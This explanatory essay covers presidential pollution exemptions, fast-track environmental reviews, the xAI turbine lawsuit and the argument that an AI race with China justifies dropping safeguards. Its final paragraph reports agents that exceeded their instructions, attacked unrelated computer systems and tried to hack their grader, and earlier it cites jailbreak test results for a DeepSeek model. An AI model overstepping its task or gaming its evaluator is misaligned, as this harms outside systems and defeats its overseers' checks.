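Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury, lead and ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Section 112(i)(4) lets the president exempt a facility for up to two years if the president determines that the technology to meet the standard "is not available" and that the exemption is in the country's national security interests. A plant that is vital to the military therefore does not qualify if it can buy the equipment it needs. The president can renew an exemption for up to two years at a time and must report each one to Congress, but the Center for American Progress points out that the law sets no deadline for these reports.

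No president had used the clause in the Act's 55-year history until Trump used it seven times in 2025, for more than 180 facilities in six industries. The facilities include about a third of the country's coal plants, nearly half of its commercial sterilizers of medical equipment, and every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore. Another proclamation in July 2026 brought the total to about 200, according to ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026) and later reporting.

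In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened an email inbox for exemption requests and gave companies until the end of the month to apply. ProPublica obtained about 3,000 pages of the correspondence. The owner of a Pennsylvania plant that burns coal waste, and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin, wrote that keeping its environmental costs low was important "for the security of the United States". The president approved the exemption 11 days later. Formosa Plastics argued that its Louisiana plant mattered to national security because it makes a type of plastic used in blood bags.

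Some of these companies may have had good reasons, since blood bags matter in a war. But the claims needed checking, and the EPA, which employs the government's experts on pollution controls, told ProPublica that it "played no role" beyond forwarding requests to the White House. ProPublica found few signs that the White House had refused anyone. One proclamation listed a Louisiana plant as being in Alabama and exempted another plant that may not exist. A review of each facility would probably have caught these mistakes.

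### The coal plant exemptions

The largest group of exemptions is for coal plants. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic metals from these plants, and gave them until July 8, 2027, to comply. The Sabin Center's *President Trump Exempts Coal-Fired Power Plants from Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* explains that Trump issued a proclamation on April 8, 2025, giving exempted plants another two years. The proclamation covered 68 plants, and a second in July added three. During the extra time, the plants would still have to meet the older, looser limits.

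In the July proclamation, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Further Promote American Energy*, Trump determined that the necessary technology does not exist in a "commercially viable form". The stricter limits might therefore force many plants to close, leaving the country short of electricity and more dependent on foreign energy. On this view, a technology that exists is still unavailable if plants cannot get it at a workable cost before the deadline.

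That is a reasonable way to read "available", and it may describe some of the plants, but probably not all of them. Several utilities had publicly said they were already installing controls to meet the new limits. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, an essay by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which is suing over the exemptions, adds that some exempt plants had reported emissions low enough to comply already. The essay also says that in October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later Trump determined that the technology was not available to them.

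### Can a court check the president's determination?

Environmental and community groups have filed five lawsuits over the exemptions in federal court in Washington. The government's main answer is that courts have no power to examine the president's determinations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), in the case about chemical plants, gives several reasons:

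- The Clean Air Act sets out in detail which decisions courts can review, and the president's exemptions are not among them.
- The president must report exemptions to Congress, which suggests that Congress meant to supervise them itself.
- A court cannot order the president to reverse a discretionary decision, and the Act does not allow this kind of suit against the EPA.
- An exemption is only a "modest extension of time" and limits nobody's rights.

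As a fallback, the department argues that a court could at most ask whether the president had "brazenly exceeded" an unambiguous law. It relies on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *NRC v. Texas*, which compared suits of this kind to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute throw in football.

The department's argument about the president is fairly strong, because the Supreme Court has long been reluctant to overrule judgments that a law assigns to the president, above all on national security. But whether a filter is on the market is an ordinary factual question, and Congress made it a separate condition from national security. If no court can review whether either condition is met, they bind only a president who chooses to obey them. The claim that exemptions limit nobody's rights also leaves out the roughly 250,000 people who live within a mile of an exempt facility, for whom the law had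 set a deadline for reducing the pollution.

Four of the five suits now form a single case. The government moved to dismiss the chemical plant suit in January 2026 and completed its reply in May. The plaintiffs were still waiting for a ruling when the Just Security essay appeared in August.

The suit over coal plants never got that far, because Judge Paul Friedman put it on hold in September 2025 at the request of the government, which was planning to repeal the 2024 limits. The plaintiffs objected that the government could "perpetually dodge review" this way, but in November he refused to reconsider. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, and the case has been on hold again since March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, last updated in July.

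The repeal in effect made the coal plants' two-year relief permanent. The exemptions were due to start in July 2027, so they will never formally begin unless someone restores the 2024 limits. They still mattered before the repeal, because an owner who learned in April 2025 that the deadline had moved to 2029 could stop spending on new controls almost a year before the EPA had finished the public process that a repeal requires. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* also attributes a surge in coal plant pollution in 2025 to the exemptions. This is doubtful because the stricter limits did not yet apply, so the exemptions could have raised pollution that year only if owners had abandoned upgrades that they would otherwise have finished early.

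### Environmental reviews in 14 and 28 days

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, does not forbid harmful projects, but it requires environmental reviews that the public and the courts can examine. Agencies write a short environmental assessment to find out whether a project's effects could be significant, and a full environmental impact statement if they could. The law ordinarily allows up to one year for an assessment and two years for an impact statement. In April 2025 the Interior Department offered to finish assessments in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28 for energy projects whose developers requested it. The offer used the definition of energy in Trump's emergency declaration, which leaves out wind and solar.

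The department relies on one of its own rules for urgent action. The official in charge must determine that an emergency exists, and may use the rule only for actions necessary to control the emergency's immediate effects. The rule would clearly cover a flood about to break a levee, but it is harder to apply to a mine, which takes months or years to start producing.

The first project was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah unused since the 1980s. The department approved its reopening on May 23, 2025, the same day as the first Campbell order and 11 days after announcing that it would use the fast procedure. It published no draft and asked for no public comments. Native American tribes had one week to respond. They raised concerns about water contamination, the transport of uranium and the fast procedure. According to Kranz's study of the energy emergency's first year, the final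 assessment describes these concerns without explaining what, if anything, the department did about them.

The department took 28 days to complete a full impact statement on expanding the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming. The expansion will give the mine access to more than nine million tons of federally owned coal. The public could comment on what the study should cover but never saw a draft. The department also used the fast procedure for a rail terminal in Utah that will be able to load 100,000 barrels of oil a day, five times its previous capacity. The department announced its decision on the terminal the same day it published the assessment, which describes consultation with tribes as "ongoing".

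Environmental reviews can take longer than they need to. Velvet-Wood was an existing mine, so the department did not have to study untouched land, and a competent team might well have finished in much less than a year. But the case for an emergency is weaker. The current owner bought the mine in 2015 and had no firm plans to reopen it until 2025. Construction began around November, more than five months after the approval, so a month of public comments need not have delayed it.

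### Washington v. Trump

Opponents of a fast review can sue over each approval. They can argue that the project would do nothing about the emergency's immediate effects, or that the official never showed there was an emergency. But a mine can open before a court rules.

In May 2025, a group of states led by Washington sued over the emergency declaration and federal agencies' use of it to shorten reviews. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order* describes the claims as involving the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act. The Interior Department's fast procedures also cover reviews under the last two. The states filed an amended complaint in January 2026, and the government asked the court to dismiss it in March.

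The judge was still considering that request when Law360 published *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*. At a hearing, the judge said the difficulty was how to handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions". If the court takes the case, it may have to judge a policy without the details of any particular mine or pipeline, but otherwise the states may have to fight each approval separately.

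### The Trans-Alaska Pipeline

Congress can also cut a review short by passing a law. In 1968 oil companies found an enormous oil field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's north coast, and planned an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez. Environmental groups sued in 1970, and a judge blocked construction. The Interior Department then spent two years on a six-volume environmental impact statement. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit stopped the project again because the pipeline needed a wider strip of public land than a 1920 law allowed. The court did not decide whether the environmental review was good enough.

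In July 1973 senators split 49 to 49 on an amendment to end the dispute over the Trans-Alaska pipeline's environmental review, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor of it. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October, and in November Congress passed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act by large majorities. The Act declared the review finished and barred further lawsuits about it. It gave people 60 days to bring constitutional claims or argue that officials had exceeded their powers under the Act. It also made the pipeline's owners pay for many kinds of damage even if they were not at fault, and set up a fund for oil spills from tankers.

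This measure was harsher than the Interior Department's fast reviews in one respect, because it closed the courts to most opponents. It was more careful in other ways. It covered only one pipeline, and Congress passed it by a public vote after a long study that anyone could read. Congress also replaced the safeguard it removed with new ones. The Interior Department's procedures are open to any number of energy projects, and officials use them before the public has seen a study.

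Congress sometimes protects the environment less than officials do. In 1979, months after the Endangered Species Committee had unanimously refused to exempt the Tennessee dam, Congress exempted it by law. The pipeline came too late to solve the crisis that had helped it through Congress, since the embargo ended in March 1974 and the first oil flowed in 1977. Still, the advantage of legislation is that supporters must win a majority for each exemption. In April 2026 Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would require Congress's consent to each presidential exemption from air pollution rules.

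| | Endangered Species Act clause | Clean Air Act section 112(i)(4) | Interior's emergency reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense; the committee must then grant the exemption | The president | The Interior official in charge of the review |
| What the official must find | The exemption is necessary for reasons of national security | The technology is not available, and the exemption is in the national security interest | An emergency exists, and the action is necessary to control its immediate effects |
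| How long it lasts | No end date in the clause | Up to two years, renewable for up to two years at a time | No fixed end date for the procedure; approvals can outlast the emergency |
| Whether a court can check it | Appeals courts can review the committee's decision, but their power to question the secretary's finding is untested | Disputed; the government argues that courts cannot | Yes, through suits over individual approvals |
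| Where the main lawsuits stand | Groups challenged the exemption in spring 2026; a court dismissed a related suit as moot in June | Coal suit on hold since March 2026; the others were awaiting a ruling in August | *Washington v. Trump*: no ruling yet reported on the March 2026 motion to dismiss |

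## How the AI race became a reason for energy exemptions

Trump's declaration of an energy emergency in January 2025 did not mention AI. At his confirmation hearing that month, however, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senators that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without more round-the-clock power. In April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI the next Manhattan Project. The same claim soon appeared in government forecasts, executive orders and court filings.

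### The July 2025 grid report

In April 2025 Trump told the Department of Energy to develop a method for finding regions that could run short of power. The department published the resulting *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) on July 7. The report warns that failing to power enough data centers to win the "AI arms race" could lead to "adversary nations shaping digital norms and controlling digital infrastructure". The department says the method is meant to guide federal action, including orders under section 202(c). The first Campbell order came six weeks before the report, so the report's projections can support only the later orders.

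The department simulated the grid in 2030 hour by hour, using weather and plant breakdowns from 12 past years. It assumed that new data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand and that all other uses would add 51. It also assumed that owners would close 104 gigawatts of reliable capacity, mostly coal, and that developers would add 209 gigawatts, mostly solar. It then counted the hours in which supply fell short.

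| | Current system | 2030, if announced closures go ahead | 2030, if no plant closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of shortage a year, national figure | 8.1 | 817.7 | 269.9 |
| Share of electricity demand not met | 0.0005% | 0.0465% | 0.0164% |
| Hours of shortage a year in PJM (mid-Atlantic) | 2.4 | 430.3 | 213.7 |
| Hours of shortage a year in MISO (Midwest) | 0 | 37.8 | 0 |

The headline in the Department of Energy's press release, that blackouts "could increase by 100 times in 2030", is based on the rise from 8 hours to 817. The second figure includes every hour with unmet demand anywhere on the grid, so it is nearly double the figure for PJM, the worst region, and higher than the number of hours any one household would be without power.

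The technical chapter also describes the shortages differently from the press release. It says grid operators would not necessarily let demand grow until the system failed. The unmet demand instead represents "the unrealizable AI and data center load growth", meaning data centers that could not connect because the grid lacked enough power for them. In that case, doing nothing would probably cause some data centers to open late or go elsewhere, which could be a serious economic loss but is a different kind of harm from a blackout in a heat wave.

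The department also applied a looser standard to closures than to new plants. It counted closures that owners had announced but not yet formally requested, while it counted new plants only if they were under construction or had firm agreements. Planners have good reason to be strict about new plants, because developers abandon many proposals. But five years is long enough for companies to respond to a shortage, and owners can decide to keep a plant open when power prices rise. The department acknowledged that regional grid operators and utilities have better data and do more detailed engineering studies.

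In *Resource adequacy*, a Niskanen Center commentary, Sercy and Levine (2025) note that analysts doubted the near-term blackout projections, but they credit the department with drawing attention to a neglected problem. The results for the Midwest support their view, since the simulated shortages there disappear if no plant closes. But in PJM, half of the shortage hours remain even if every old plant stays open. PJM would then need about 10.5 gigawatts of perfectly reliable new capacity to meet the department's standard, and the department assumed that new data centers there would add about 15 gigawatts of demand. Without those data centers, PJM would have roughly enough power for its other customers.

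### Faster permits for data centers

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. It accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. According to the plan, environmental permitting and other regulations "make it almost impossible" to build the infrastructure for AI (quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*). The order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), aims to "vault the United States further into the lead". This wording implies that the country is already ahead, whereas Burgum had warned of losing.

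The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average. It also covers power lines, semiconductor factories and other related projects. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists loans, grants and tax incentives among the available support. The order's list of eligible power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

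The order does not depend on an emergency or a national security finding, and it cannot suspend a law. Agencies must use their existing powers. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* points out that much of the order requires changes to existing regulations, which take a long time and are likely to be challenged in court. That makes it slower than a section 202(c) order, but opponents can object before the rules change.

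### Nuclear licensing and radiation limits

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025, the same day as the first Campbell order and the approval of the Velvet-Wood mine. One of the four listed a global race to dominate AI among the challenges facing the country. Another directed the Energy Department to start designating AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities.

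Executive Order 14300, the order that affects safeguards most directly, concerns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses civilian reactors. Trump accused the commission of trying to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the economic and geopolitical downsides. Only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order tells the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and on applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. It also tells the commission to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026.

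The commission must also reconsider two principles behind its radiation rules. The first, the linear no-threshold model, is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no completely safe level. The second, which follows from the first, is that plant operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limits. Trump's order calls this approach flawed and tells the commission to consider fixed limits instead.

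Scientists disagree about the model because the effects of very small doses are hard to measure. The commission considered this argument in 2021 and rejected three petitions to abandon the model, and the wish to build reactors faster adds no new evidence about cancer. In January 2026, Wright dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from the Energy Department's own rules.

The commission has been working faster. In December 2025, its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about nine months ahead of the original schedule, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. The staff had begun the review in 2024 under the old radiation rules. That same year, Congress passed a bipartisan law telling the commission to become more efficient. So the commission could save a good deal of time without loosening its radiation limits.

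The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is less independent than it was. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The remaining members know that he may dismiss them too if they refuse to relax a rule.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The dispute over xAI's gas turbines links AI to an air pollution safeguard more directly than any of these orders does. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, develops the model Grok and has two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus 2. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers to get power quickly.

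At the first site, xAI began running turbines in 2024 without air permits, and local officials treated units that stayed less than a year as exempt. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and others appealed. That December, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned compilation of records about the dispute.

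xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It started in the summer of 2025 and had 57 turbines there by June 2026, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). That July, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported that emails from regulators put the number at 59, about twice what xAI had acknowledged.

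The NAACP sued in April 2026 over the 27 turbines it then knew about. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* estimates that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, up to 180 tons of fine particles, and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. The nearest homes are half a mile away. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports later allegations of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. These figures are for potential emissions, and Earthjustice is not a neutral source because it represents the NAACP. But potential emissions usually determine whether a plant needs a permit. The federal threshold for a major source is 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde.

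Mississippi's environmental regulator decided that the trailer-mounted turbines were "mobile sources", which are exempt from the permits a power plant needs. In March 2026 it approved permits for several permanent turbines and let xAI use the temporary ones until the permanent ones were ready, according to a letter from Governor Tate Reeves quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*. Earthjustice replies that the EPA had ruled in January that such turbines do need permits. In its motion to dismiss, xAI argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that states are mainly responsible for enforcing air quality standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

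### The government tries to end the case

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters when regulators do not act. In June 2026 the federal government asked to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) cites the energy emergency and an order making "global AI dominance" national policy. It also includes a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the military's chief AI officer. Stanley said that Grok was one of only three leading AI models suitable for critical work on classified networks, and that it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. He warned that the military would be less able to "keep pace with adversaries" if xAI could not keep improving the model.

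The government did not ask the judge to assess any of this. It argued that its reasons "do not dictate" the outcome, because a decision not to enforce a law belongs to the executive branch. It also did not use the Clean Air Act's procedure for an energy emergency. The government gave the emergency and the race as its reasons for wanting the case to end, but no one would have had to prove either.

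The legal argument has some merit, because the NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day, all of which would go to the US Treasury, and prosecutors normally choose which violations to pursue. But Congress specified in the Act that the government can block a citizen suit by bringing its own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently. By contrast, the law on private suits over fraud against federal programs explicitly lets the government dismiss them.

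Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the head of the EPA could join the case but could not end it on his own. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that the government had already appealed, treating the lack of a decision as a refusal, and that the Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case. xAI had told the court in a brief supporting the appeal that the military was using Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict".

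On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company has lost its main argument for not needing permits. A win for the government would have mattered well beyond Mississippi, because nearly every major federal environmental law allows similar suits, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* explains.

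Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok and would miss it, but weaker evidence that the military needs these turbines to run without permits or the required pollution controls. Colossus 2 also serves a commercial chatbot, and the government quotes no passage that shows how much of Colossus 2's computing power the military uses. The NAACP wants the turbines to stop only until xAI has the permits. Mississippi approved the permanent turbines less than a year after the first temporary ones arrived, so following the ordinary procedure from the start might have delayed xAI by some months.

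A sudden shutdown in wartime could still do harm, but a judge weighs the public interest, including national security, before ordering a company to stop. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training because it found that the need for realistic training against submarines outweighed the possible harm to whales. If the military needs part of Colossus 2, Brown can hear the evidence and let enough turbines keep running to power that part.

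### Do the exempted plants serve data centers?

The Energy Department assumed that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030, about half of the total growth it assumed. It took that figure from the middle of a range of outside estimates, from about 33 to 109 gigawatts. It also assumed that data centers used 166 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 19 gigawatts on average, so their demand would more than triple in seven years. Not all of that demand is for AI, and some of it may never appear, because companies sometimes propose the same data center to several utilities while they look for the fastest connection. But even the lowest estimate would be a large increase.

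Some of the exempted plants are more closely connected to this growth than others. Nobody can trace power from a particular plant to a particular customer on a shared grid, so the best test is whether a plant is in a region where data centers are causing a shortage. The oil and gas units at Eddystone are in such a region, PJM, which has the largest simulated shortage and 29 percent of the expected new data center demand. Campbell and the two Indiana plants are in MISO, which has 12 percent of that demand. The orders in Washington State and Colorado cover areas with much smaller simulated shortages. However, the department can delay a closure only where an owner is planning one.

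Many of the other exemptions have little to do with data centers. Oil produces less than one percent of American electricity, so drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and a rail terminal for crude oil in Utah will do little to power data centers. Medical sterilizers and iron ore plants only use electricity. Uranium from Velvet-Wood could eventually fuel reactors, but a mine does not relieve a shortage of power plants. For these projects, the administration relied on the broader energy emergency or on other national security arguments.

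The treatment of wind and solar power is harder to reconcile with the claim about the AI race. Of the 209 gigawatts of new capacity in the department's simulation, 124 are solar, 32 are wind and 31 are batteries. The projected shortages assume that developers finish all this capacity, so each wind or solar farm that the administration blocks would worsen the shortages under the department's own method.

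In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind farms, citing national security risks such as interference with radar. One of them, a 2.6-gigawatt project, would supply Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. By early February 2026, judges had allowed work on all five to resume.

The administration has a reasonable point that wind and solar are less dependable than gas, but this does not explain why a country short of power would turn solar away. Data centers run day and night, and the simulated shortages come mostly in winter, when solar panels produce little. Only 22 gigawatts of the planned additions are what the department calls firm, meaning they can run regardless of the weather. These are good reasons to value a gigawatt of solar less than a gigawatt of gas.

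### Firm power takes years to build

Supporters of the exemptions can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that old plants should stay open. Data centers can be built in a year or two, as xAI has shown. A new gas plant often takes longer, partly because manufacturers have long waiting lists for large turbines, and a new reactor takes longer still. If demand grows as expected, existing plants are among the few sources of firm power the country can count on before 2030. A closed plant is also hard to reopen, as the department argued about Campbell. Keeping some old plants open could even be cleaner, if data center companies would otherwise install dozens of gas turbines near people's homes.

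This is a strong argument for delaying some plant closures, especially in regions where the extra capacity would remove most of the risk. Grid operators and state commissions can act on it by paying an owner to keep a plant ready and charging the cost to the data centers that need it. They can also connect a data center sooner if it agrees to use less power when supply is tight. None of these steps requires exempting a plant from mercury limits or preventing its neighbors from taking it to court.

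These ordinary methods may not work fast enough for everyone who wants to build by 2030, in which case some data centers would have to wait. Whether that wait is an emergency depends on what the United States would lose to China in the meantime, which grid simulations can't measure.

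## The argument from competition with China, premise by premise

Officials who cite the race with China seldom set out the whole argument. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, summarizes it fairly before criticizing it. Whichever country first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, will gain a permanent advantage. The United States should therefore move as fast as it can and keep advanced chips away from China. To justify dropping a safeguard, the argument needs five premises:

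1. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage.
2. China is racing for that lead and is close to it.
3. The safeguard costs time that matters.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the safeguard prevents.
5. There is no cheaper way to keep the lead.

Evidence about AI and China can support the first two premises for every safeguard at once, but whether the other three hold depends on the safeguard. For example, publishing a safety policy takes much less time than pausing a training run, and it prevents different harms.

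No single advocate makes the best case for all five premises. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, argues at length that an AI lead matters and that China could take it. Anthropic would profit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, but it does not use the argument against safeguards. Those who do are mostly politicians and officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Lawfare, said that "speed wins" in military AI and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

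### How long an AI lead lasts

Anthropic gives two reasons why a lead could last. First, when a model becomes much better at finding software flaws or coordinating drones, the government that controls it can use the new ability within weeks. Second, AI speeds up research, including research on AI. A lab with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods, and use its improved models to build the next ones.

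Even a short lead can be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same kind of flaws to break into American systems. Part of the advantage of being first lasts after a rival catches up, because the bugs stay fixed.

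So far, though, leads in AI have tended to shrink. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. The Lowy Institute compares AI to the atomic bomb. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and did not give Washington lasting control over Moscow. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest.

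Advocates can reply that the gaps of 2024 closed when AI was doing little AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If this continues, a six-month lead could matter far more than it did two years ago. The claim that the leader would pull away is still a forecast, since a follower's models can help with research too.

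If a rival can steal or copy an advance within months, it will soon have whatever the United States gained by dropping a safeguard, so better security at the labs would protect more of the US lead than extra speed would.

### How close China is

By most accounts, China's models are close to American ones in quality, but China has far less computing power to run and improve them. In May 2026, Anthropic put the best American models at least several months ahead, and Brookings gives a gap of several months or more. Anthropic also cites an analysis estimating that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Google and Amazon add to the American supply with their own AI chips.

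Chinese companies also have less money. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centers. But Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

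Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to talented Chinese researchers and to two ways around American controls. Chinese labs buy banned chips from smugglers or rent them in foreign data centers. In one case, federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Labs also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

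If Anthropic is right, Chinese labs are close behind partly because they copy American models. A lab can catch up by copying, but it needs its own advances to overtake. A safeguard that delays the release of an American model would also delay its distillation, since outsiders can distill a model only once they can query it. The delay wouldn't slow Chinese labs' own research, so American developers could not pause for years without risk, but they would be unlikely to lose the lead by pausing for a few weeks.

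### Whether China is racing

In 2025 the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the government mainly wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

Later Chinese plans fit this account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors, points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. A state project to build AGI would probably require pooling the country's computing power, which the government has not done.

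Some American commentators disagree. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* calls AGI central to Xi Jinping's strategy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. China's 2017 national plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying commercial models for drone swarms and cyberattacks. A government could also hide a large program, although the chips and power plants it needs would be hard to hide.

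The evidence supports a modest version of the race claim, that China wants to be a leading AI power and that several of its companies would build AGI if they could. It does not show a national sprint to build superintelligence before the United States does. This weakens the case for dropping safeguards, because a rival focused on using AI in industry is less likely to win suddenly while American developers spend a month on tests.

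Chinese officials have at least said that China would have AI rules too, whereas supporters of the race argument also claim that rules would bind only Americans. The State Council, China's cabinet, has been working on a general AI law since 2023. A 2024 resolution that Xi helped to draft proposed an "AI security oversight system". In February 2025, Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes with government support. Later that year, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global governance that called for AI to be safe and controllable.

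The Chinese government talks about AI risk, but Chinese labs do much less about it than their best American competitors. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common trick for getting around their safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

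### What a safeguard costs in time

Politicians usually assert that safeguards are slow without estimating the delay. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing, accept in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a developer who ignores safety can build AGI faster and more easily. Abiri disagrees, citing companies that say good rules help them work faster because they know what the law expects. He also cites research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness. But that research mostly concerns established industries over many years, and a delay of a few months matters more in AI.

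Safeguards differ greatly in how much delay they cause. A company can write and publish a safety framework while its models are training. Testing a finished model may delay its release by weeks, but the company already has the model and can keep working on the next one, so its technical lead need not shrink. A limit on how quickly AI may take over AI research would deliberately slow the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes that Congress enact such a limit along with required audits. Even a delay in training can set back AI capabilities by much less time than the delay itself. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

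A safeguard's effect on competition also depends on which companies it binds. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the actual race to AGI as one between American companies. A company that tests its models voluntarily may lose customers to an American competitor that does not. If a law requires the same tests of all of them, none falls behind the others by testing, and the only remaining worry is the American lead over China. Anyone making the argument honestly would estimate the delay in weeks and compare it with a lead of several months.

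### Weighing a lost lead against a disaster

Anthropic's main fear about losing to China is that powerful AI could let a dictatorship rule without depending on human enforcers. The Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and better AI would make such repression cheaper and more thorough. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Nobody can rule out a permanent AI-run dictatorship, which would be among the worst things that could happen.

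Rendall and colleagues answer that racing is also dangerous. The United States could lose the race anyway. Fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, especially over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. And people could lose control of AI, in which case it would matter little which country had built it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

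Amodei describes a small incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions, attacking computer systems unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.
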